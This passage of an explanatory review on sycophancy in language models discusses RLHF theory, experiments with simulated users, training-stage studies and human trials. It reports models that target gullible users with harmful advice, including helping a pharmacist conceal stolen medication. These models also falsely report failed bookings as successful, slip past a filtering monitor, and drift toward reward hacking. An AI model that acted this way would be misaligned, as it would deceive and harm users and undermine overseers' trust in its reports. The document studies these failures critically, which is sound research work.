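$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before this stage, $r$ is the reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimisation pressure $\beta$ is the inverse of $\lambda$, the weight on that penalty in the earlier formula. In this idealised form, training only shifts probability towards higher-reward replies among those the model could already have given.

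Now let $A$ be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

$$P_{\text{after}}(A=1) - P_{\text{before}}(A=1) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(A,\, e^{\beta r})}{Z}$$

where the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, describes the replies of the model before training. So sycophancy increases exactly when the agreeing replies among them tend to have the larger weights $e^{\beta r}$. Under light pressure, the change is roughly

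$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where $p$ is the share of replies that agreed before training and the two $\bar r$ terms are the average rewards for agreeing and for correcting. This gives a simple condition. At least at first, training makes the model more sycophantic if agreement earns more reward on average than correction, and less sycophantic if it earns less.

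An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model endorses a false belief 30% of the time before training, and every agreeing reply earns 0.5 more reward than every correcting one. The table shows how often the model endorses the belief after training, and how that changes if correcting replies earn 0.5 more instead, or if developers subtract 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing reply.

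| Optimisation pressure $\beta$ | Agreement earns 0.5 more | Correction earns 0.5 more | Agreement earns 0.5 more, minus a penalty of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 21% | 30% |
| 2 | 54% | 14% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 5% | 30% |

Under the usual formula for fitting a reward model, a gap of 0.5 arises if raters pick the agreeing reply over the correcting one 62% of the time, which does not require them to be especially vain. The result also depends heavily on the starting point, because training has little agreement to amplify in a model that already reliably gets the facts right. If the model had endorsed the belief only 1% of the time before training, a pressure of 4 would have raised that to just 7%.

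Raters' bias enters the reward through comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply and average them over all such pairs. They prove that agreement earns more reward on average exactly when this number is positive, provided that the reward model can represent the raters' choices accurately. (If it can't, the bias has to be larger than the reward model's error before the conclusion follows.)

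Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when light training on their preferences would make the model less sycophantic. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, but the tenth loses 99% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds, which determine the effect of light training, are slightly negative. Under heavy training, rare replies matter even more. A few flattering replies that score extremely well can raise sycophancy even when flattery scores worse on average, because $e^{\beta r}$ grows so quickly.

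Balancing the data politically would not remove the bias toward agreement. Raters who like replies that agree with the user will reward left-wing answers to left-wing users and right-wing answers to right-wing users, so a reward model can learn to score agreement highly even when the data covers both sides of every issue equally.

To see how common the reward gap is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then had a different model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply was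 sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less often on the others. An RLHF-trained version of that model was also more sycophantic than the version before RLHF.

This supports the theory fairly well, but by the same figures, the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The agreeing and correcting replies also came from different instructions, so part of the gap may come from the reward favouring an encouraging style. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by commercial standards. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that sycophancy is a predictable result of RLHF when the feedback favours agreement and the model's representation of what people want is too simple.

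The last column of the table illustrates a remedy that Shapira and colleagues derive. They prove that subtracting the right amount from the reward for endorsing a false belief stops sycophancy from rising, while changing the trained model as little as possible in other respects. They have not tested this penalty, but they cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. The penalty requires knowing that the user is wrong and reliably detecting when the model agrees. Detection is hard because people often agree by implication, and because a model trained with the penalty may find replies that the detector misses. Even if both requirements are met, the penalty only returns the model to its starting rate of sycophancy, which in the example means endorsing a false belief 30% of the time.

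### An experiment with simulated users

Paid raters usually judge replies written to someone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied what happens when the feedback comes from the users themselves, such as through thumbs-up clicks. It came out the year before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. The model replied to simulated users, and a second language model rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale from 1 to 10. They treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as if users had clicked thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had clicked thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, collected new conversations with the updated model,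 and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. Their prompts included 128,000 different openings in four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated users reward | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or gambling | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Not hearing that the booking failed | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
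| Action advice | A good time after trying something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that users try it more often |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse the user's views, however extreme |

Before this training, the model behaved well apart from some of its advice and frequent political agreement. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets and scratch cards considers selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for more. The trained model calls the plan clever, tells her she would only be borrowing, and advises her on how to keep the inventory looking right.

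Not every therapy user is likely to want this, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which most users rewarded sensible advice. Only a minority were "gameable", meaning harmful replies could win their approval. The model could see short notes on each user from earlier conversations, and the notes on gameable users suggested they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

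The model earned the most reward by telling the two groups apart, because encouraging everybody would have annoyed the other 98% and advising everybody sensibly would have lost the approval of the 2%. In another version, the notes didn't use the word "gullible" and differed only in hints about the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.

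Standard tests mostly missed this. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models through two of Sharma and colleagues' tests for sycophancy and a test for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

They also tried two safeguards. One was to mix ordinary safety training into every round. This made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

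The other safeguard worked better. GPT-4o-mini removed conversations it judged harmful before they could influence training. This often reduced the harm, though no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the model being trained stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage users instead, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter had access to the error messages, and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but it still let this gentler steering through. In the therapy and political settings, the filter recognised most of the bad replies, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

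The study shows convincingly that training on approval can teach a model to manipulate people selectively without anyone intending it. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens in commercial training. The basic experiment used user feedback as the only reward, whereas OpenAI combined thumbs-up clicks with rewards for accuracy and safety. Some of the settings are also contrived. For example, the booking tool always fails, and users who take harmful advice reliably enjoy themselves. Williams and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of exploitable users is enough for a model to learn manipulation. That seems reasonable, particularly because real users have given more thumbs-up clicks to some conversations that risked disempowering them.

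The models were small even for 2024. Problematic behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, so the result isn't limited to Llama. Direct replications with newer models or real users seem to be scarce, and Williams and colleagues point out that training a model on real people's feedback in such settings would be costly and perhaps unethical. The closest evidence from real people they cite is a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about lower-stakes factual and coding questions.

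The experiment also doesn't test slow influence over weeks, which is the danger in the earlier example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and produced little more harm than training over one or two steps. They suspect that their method was too weak for the task.

### Where pleasing ends and intent begins

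A model that flatters everyone has learned what its raters like. Picking out gullible users and giving them worse advice looks more like deliberate deception, so people might call a model that does this misaligned in the narrow sense, as if it had goals of its own.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, make this easier to think about by separating four things that people may mean by manipulation:

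- **Incentive.** Influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent.** The system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness.** The person doesn't realise how the system is trying to influence them.
- **Harm.** The person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

They stress that "intent" in this sense implies nothing about whether a machine has a mind, and that it doesn't excuse the people who built the machine.

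The incentive in the user-feedback experiment is certain, because the researchers created it. False claims about bookings are covert, since the simulated user can't see the error, and the simulated harm is obvious. Intent is harder to establish, because the favourite-colour result has more than one possible explanation. The model exploited whatever clue was available, which could be a sign of cunning, but a rule such as "encourage users whose notes mention red" would produce the same behaviour without any thought about what the user will do next.

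Williams and colleagues looked for intent by giving a trained therapy model a scratchpad to reason in before it replied. In one example, a man who has been off methamphetamine for three days is exhausted and afraid of losing his job. When the notes describe him as dependent on the chatbot, the model plans in its scratchpad to tell him that a small dose is just what he needs, partly "to keep him coming back to therapy". When the notes describe him as willing to examine the effects of his addiction, the model plans to help him get through the week without the drug, and does so.

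This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the instructions required the model to keep explaining why it had each goal until it reached the root of its motivation. It therefore had to state a motive, whether or not it was the real one. The model's reasoning can also be careless. In the same example, it calls the man an amazing taxi driver in its reply, although the notes say he owns a restaurant. Most of the traces contained nothing sinister. In them, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, even when the researchers made that nearly impossible by adding that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him.

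Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. The model was trained without a scratchpad and rewarded only for its replies, but its reasoning still changed to fit them. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes a similar change in other tasks, where a model's reasoning went from genuine to self-justifying as reinforcement learning continued, although the training did not act directly on the reasoning. The traces are therefore good evidence that training on approval can change how a model explains itself, but poor evidence about why it acted, because its written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply.

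A better test would look at what the model does when its usual approach stops working. Carroll and colleagues suggest something like this when they discuss whether a system adapts to keep its influence over a person. Suppose the notes showed that a gullible user had recently started giving encouragement a thumbs-down. A model planning for approval would change its tactics without further training, while one following a fixed rule would keep encouraging him. The switch from false claims to gentle discouragement in the booking setting doesn't count, because it took more training.

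The experiment so far shows that the model had an incentive to manipulate and acted on it, but not that it planned to. Whether this counts as narrow misalignment depends partly on how the term is defined. The therapy model might already qualify under Shah and colleagues' definition, which covers learned biases.

### Whether approval-seeking spreads to other kinds of cheating

Approval-seeking would be more worrying if a model that learned to please people also learned to pursue high reward by any means, because the problem would then extend beyond how the assistant talks. Denison and colleagues (2024) investigated this by training models on a series of tasks that began with sycophancy and led up to tampering with their own rewards. According to Williams and colleagues, the series had to be carefully designed, and the most serious behaviour appeared only in very rare cases.

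Williams and colleagues found a more modest spread in their own models. After one model had learned to give bad advice, they moved it to the booking setting, where it also consistently claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Something general had carried over, perhaps a tendency to tell people whatever pleases them. But both settings reward pleasing a user, so the result doesn't show that flattery leads to other kinds of cheating.

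Newer studies mostly start from reward hacking in programming, where a model passes the tests without doing the task properly. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models became more misaligned on a range of evaluations at about the time they learned to hack their rewards, while training runs that never learned to hack showed no such change. Prompts that presented hacking as acceptable largely prevented this broader misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, found a weaker effect. A version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking gave no misaligned answers on the main test, although an internal feature associated with a toxic persona became more active. Neither result shows what would have happened if the models had first learned to flatter users.

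There is also evidence that sycophancy can increase while reward hacking decreases. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods for making a model more consistent with itself reliably suppressed reward hacking and increased sycophancy. The paper suggests that this is because hacking a test takes a narrow trick that varies from case to case, whereas agreeing with the user works almost anywhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a kind of reward hacking, which is sensible if the term covers any behaviour that exploits a flawed reward, but a method that reduces other kinds of reward hacking may not reduce sycophancy.

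The evidence that flattery leads to worse behavior is fairly weak. A model can learn one form of approval-seeking and apply it in another setting, but the best-known attempt to move a model from sycophancy to reward tampering needed a lot of help from the researchers.

### Whether the agreement was there already

Until recently, most studies measured finished models, so it was hard to tell which stage of training had made them sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage. It measured how often each model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, agreed with the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice. The table shows the scores before and after preference training, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies.

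| Model | Gives up correct answers | Agrees with opinions | Protects self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the preceding stage, supervised fine-tuning. The largest rise after that stage was an 11.7-point increase in agreement with users' opinions. It came from OLMo 3's final round of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check and doesn't use human approval.

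In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with the same 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave up a correct answer in 12% of conversations when the user objected, and this rose to 32% after preference training. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues' simulated users kept escalating, up to citing sources for the wrong answer, and the model gave up most of its correct answers even before preference training. Blank and colleagues used a single objection each time, which left more room for an increase.

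Preference training caused the increase by somehow passing on a large model's sycophancy through replies that looked harmless. The developers of OLMo 3 had built half of their preference pairs by taking the better reply from this model, Qwen3-32B, and the worse one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model was 22.5 times more sycophantic than the small one when users objected to its answers. Yet across the whole dataset, the preferred replies agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred one just 10.6% of the time.

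Blank and colleagues checked this by swapping the labels in the pairs from the two Qwen models. Training on the original pairs produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. They also tried to find and remove the responsible examples, but removing as many as 60,000 didn't help. This is good evidence that preference training can cause sycophancy. It is also a problem for the simplest version of the theory, because a preference for agreement in the comparisons can't have been the cause.

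Part of the confusion comes from using one word for several behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested 13 copies of open models from different stages of training and found two patterns with different origins. Every base model shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. When the user simply objected to an answer, however, base models mostly kept it, while every model that had gone through later training gave in more often. If the objection named another answer, most of the later models abandoned answers they had been sure of nearly as readily as those they had been unsure of, which suggests they were complying rather than weighing evidence.

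Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 copies of models from 30 lines of development and found that both behaviours usually appeared before the later stages of training. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 gave in to opposing opinions much more often once developers added instruction-like text in the middle of pre-training. Later training moved the average up or down, typically by about 11 percentage points. Their result on base models conflicts with Yao and colleagues', perhaps because they wrote the model's first answer for it, and a model may be more likely to abandon an answer it didn't generate.

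Huang and Cai found that models built from the same base often gave in on different questions, depending on how developers had trained them afterwards. Two assistants with the same average score could therefore fail different users.

These studies show that approval isn't the only source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out that it contributes. The preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 came largely from AI models writing and judging replies, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens when developers reward models for users' clicks. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that commercial models wrote much of the material for supervised fine-tuning. Those models had been through preference training themselves, so human taste may have influenced the studied models before their own preference training. The mixed results also roughly fit Shapira and colleagues' theory that training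 amplifies existing agreement if the reward favours it and reduces it if the reward doesn't.

Role-play is another possible explanation. A base model continues text, and plenty of text contains obliging assistants and people being told what they hope to hear. A sycophantic model may therefore be playing a familiar character rather than seeking approval. The fine-tuning datasets that Yang and colleagues linked most strongly to sycophancy tended to involve personas, which offers some indirect support. Role-play alone can't explain the user-feedback experiment, because the same prompts mostly produced harmless replies before training. But it might explain why the harmful behaviour appeared so quickly, if training only had to make the model more likely to adopt a character it could already play.

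Memory could produce agreement without changing the model, because it puts a user's opinions into the prompt, and even base models defer to claims in their prompts. But the targeting that Williams and colleagues found didn't require memory. When they removed the notes and left only hints in the user's first message, the model still learned to identify gameable users, although subtle hints sometimes meant it took two turns instead of one. When they gave both groups identical openings, so that the model could distinguish them only from the rest of the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with everyone else.

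## What agreeable assistants do to users' judgement and relationships

Experiments with simulated users can show how approval affects a model, but measuring the model's effect on people requires real users. Researchers have therefore had several thousand volunteers from the general population talk to chatbots about quarrels, family troubles and everyday decisions. The harms studied this way are much milder than delusions.

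### One conversation about a quarrel

The best-known experiments come from researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, 2026) described two of them as a preprint in 2025 and added a third when it appeared in *Science* in 2026.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. The prompts included 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work. Another 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had ruled against the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them, and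 endorsed the potentially harmful actions 47% of the time.

In the paper's headline result, models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero, and a relative increase from zero is undefined. On the advice requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. If the 48% difference there is also in percentage points, the models endorsed it about 87% of the time.

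The rates for advice and harmful actions count only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the action, which for a typical model left 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements. Cheng and colleagues report that other ways of counting gave the same pattern. In the Reddit test, the models had to give only a verdict, and random answers would have sided with the poster half the time. The 51% may therefore reflect poor judgement as well as a bias towards the user.

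The experiments on people are more informative. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the same forum and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or said they were in the wrong. The second repeated this with 801 people and told some of them that a human had written the reply. In the third, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between the approving and disapproving versions, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

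| What participants rated | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, human or AI source | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, about 75% apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving version, compared with 50% after the approving one. A friendlier tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

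The main weakness is the comparison used for the real quarrels, where the researchers instructed the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The one-point difference could mean that approval made people surer of themselves, that condemnation made them less sure, or some of each. The experiment had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval, and no group that skipped the conversation. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial assistants do, so the experiment roughly compares an ordinary assistant with one told to condemn the user's actions.

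It is also unclear who was right in the real quarrels. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous, fairly low-stakes situations, such as excluding someone or getting involved in someone else's business, so some participants who refused to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. Reddit users had given a verdict on the imagined disputes, but in those the participants were judging conduct that wasn't their own.

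### Three weeks of advice

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) addresses the comparison problem by using a neutral chatbot. A model wrote each reply without instructions to take a side, and a second step removed any leftover validation. The paper, which shares two authors with the *Science* study, reports five preregistered studies, in which the researchers recorded their plans before collecting data. The studies included 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations with versions of GPT-4o.

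The first study found that people wanted emotional support and reassurance about their strengths much more from friends and family than from an AI. In the second, participants discussed a personal situation with one of the chatbots. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher on these kinds of support, but no higher on practical advice.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally go to for advice. After talking to the sycophantic chatbot, they expected it to take more effort to make this person understand them ($d = 0.18$). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough ($d = 0.26$). $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

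The three-week study is the most important of the five. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about questionable things the user had done or was considering, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

| Outcome | Sycophantic group compared with neutral | Size ($d$) | Statistically significant? |
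|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot for advice | Weaker | 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower | 0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | About the same | 0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | About the same | 0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | About the same | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | About the same | 0.06 | No |

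Average social satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral one. A random person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a random person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference is small for one person, but it could matter across hundreds of millions of users if it lasts.

Ibrahim and colleagues think participants were judging their friends against the chatbot. In the neutral group, participants felt more understood by people than by their chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group this gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction between the groups. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised the chatbots, not how understood people felt, so something else could have caused both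 the smaller gap and the difference in satisfaction.

Three of the four main outcomes showed no significant difference, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure. About 16% of people in the chatbot groups did not complete every session, though dropout was similar across those groups. The study could also have overstated the harm from sycophancy, because its topics made harm unusually likely, or understated it, because the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. A commercial assistant with memory might come to seem more like a confidant.

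A further experiment, which the paper describes in a footnote, complicates the *Science* result. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,099 people discuss conflicts with chatbots. The sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Perhaps much of the earlier effect came from the disapproving chatbot, which pushed people to think about the other side. The results may also differ because feeling that you were right is not quite the same as blaming someone else. An experiment that compared approving, neutral and disapproving chatbots using the questions from the *Science* study would help to settle this.

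### Why people choose agreement

Participants in the *Science* study trusted the approving chatbot more and said they were more likely to return to it, which suggests that people like approval. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this preference more directly in their fifth study. 500 people had short conversations with the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, which were unlabelled, and then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance.

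People who chose the agreeable chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot more often called its advice objective. This gives some support to the argument that adults may choose an agreeable companion knowingly. But Cheng and colleagues found that participants called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) also cites Noshin and colleagues' finding that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy.

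Users who notice that an assistant is sycophantic may still trust it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with either a chatbot or another person. They rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more rational, convincing and trustworthy.

People seem to like agreement only up to a point. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy first, one had no special instructions, and the other two were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. In separate tests where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version finished with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, the default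 version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

Participants nevertheless rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default on satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5), respect and trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. A company may therefore lose some approval if it makes an already agreeable assistant franker, and may not gain much if it makes the assistant more flattering. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

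### Trials that found little or no effect

In the same experiment, people changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the four versions. But participants became less confident in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% with the default. Naveed and Fain also had 198 people revise emails using the assistants' feedback, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. The emails were simple complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, which perhaps left little for better feedback to improve.

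Other experiments have found stronger effects on opinions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises research in which people's opinions became more extreme, and they grew more certain of them, after talking to agreeable models. They also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. The three-week study did not find that people rated themselves further above average, so the higher self-ratings may depend on the topic or fade quickly.

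Effects on what people do are harder to find. In the experiment by Maier and colleagues, participants made real donation decisions, which did not differ between those who had talked to a chatbot, those who had talked to a person and those who had received no advice. A charity appeal is very different from a quarrel with a sister, but the result is a reason not to treat trust in an adviser as proof of influence.

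People report acting on personal advice from AI assistants. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues assigned 2,302 UK residents to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about hobbies if they were in the control group. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% said the same, which makes the first figure less striking. Among those who considered their problem very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

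Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over chatting about hobbies, and well-being was temporarily lower after the advice conversations. This is not evidence that the advice was harmful. Luettgau and colleagues screened out potentially harmful replies, which were only 0.09% of the total, and did not compare more and less agreeable versions. Their study mainly shows that many people say they followed a chatbot's advice. They may not follow it blindly, since *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom followed moral advice that came with bad reasons.

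In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with it. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. But in every group, participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, including greater loneliness.

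### Heavy use and slow effects

Lonely people may have more reason to talk to a chatbot, which could explain the link between heavy use and loneliness even if chatbots make nobody lonelier. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users are lonely, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone's loneliness. Half of the lonely users become heavy users, but only a fifth of the others do. Of the 290 heavy users, 150 (52%) are lonely, compared with 150 (21%) of the 710 light users. Heavy users are therefore about two and a half times as likely to be lonely.

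Researchers can adjust for how people felt at the start, but not for everything that happens afterwards. Someone whose partner leaves in the second week may become lonelier and spend more evenings with the chatbot. Random assignment deals with this because, on average, breakups are equally common in each group. Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely decided how much to use the chatbot. Their results are therefore consistent with heavy use being harmful and with it having no effect.

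A longer study has the same difficulty. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the Character.AI app, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using it intensively, for companionship, or to share personal matters tended to report lower well-being, which the researchers linked to spending less time with other people in person.

The link is weak. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity of use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each additional standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations higher well-being. Heavier use was therefore associated with only about 0.02 standard deviations lower well-being through reduced time with people. Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being,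 so chatting may have reduced time with friends, or people with few friends may have chatted more.

The study also lost 62.9% of its participants, mostly because they had left the platform that the researchers used to recruit them. The most intensive users and people with higher initial well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, but it cannot remove bias from differences they did not measure. The survey also did not measure sycophancy, so even a clear harm might have come from the companionship itself rather than from sycophancy.

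Short trials are better at showing cause, but they can miss effects that build up slowly. If an agreeable assistant lowered people's satisfaction with their friends by 0.01 standard deviations a week, the difference after three weeks would be 0.03, and a trial would need about 17,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting it. After 50 weeks the difference would be 0.5, and 63 people per group would be enough. The three-week study had roughly 340 per group, so it could easily have missed such a gradual decline.

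Real effects may not grow steadily, because people may tire of praise or learn to discount it. In the three-week study, the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a quick adjustment than a gradual change. But participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot over the three weeks, and nobody knows where that would have levelled off.

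### The other person in the quarrel

Someone who decides not to apologise affects at least one other person, who never agreed to take part in the conversation. Sycophantic replies may contribute to such decisions by drawing attention away from that person. Cheng and colleagues found that these replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that advice from their sycophantic chatbot was more self-focused than advice from their other chatbots.

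Both people in a dispute may ask an assistant about it. Naveed and Fain gave models 1,591 disputes, each told once from either side. The strongly sycophantic version told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 63% of the disputes, while the default version did so in 25%. Tossing a coin for each side would also clear both a quarter of the time, so the default figure alone doesn't demonstrate bias. It does mean that the same assistant could side with each of two flatmates in an argument.

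None of these studies collected responses from the other person involved. They measured what users said they intended to do or what they wrote for the experiment, so they don't show whether anyone received an apology or whether a friendship survived. Anderson and colleagues point out that companies optimise for each user's satisfaction and mostly don't measure the effects on others either.

Claims about harm to people other than the users are conjecture so far. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when people turn to AI companions, their friends and relatives lose company and support too, which could weaken communities if it were common enough, but their survey covered only the users. In the three-week experiment, people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others as people who used the neutral one.

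In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated a class of 20 students who could take their worries to friends or to a chatbot. With an affirming chatbot, the simulated students ended up less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than in a class without one. This result follows partly from the simulation's rules, under which self-reliance can fall only when a student consults the AI. Tamai and Dan write that the numbers do not measure effects on people.

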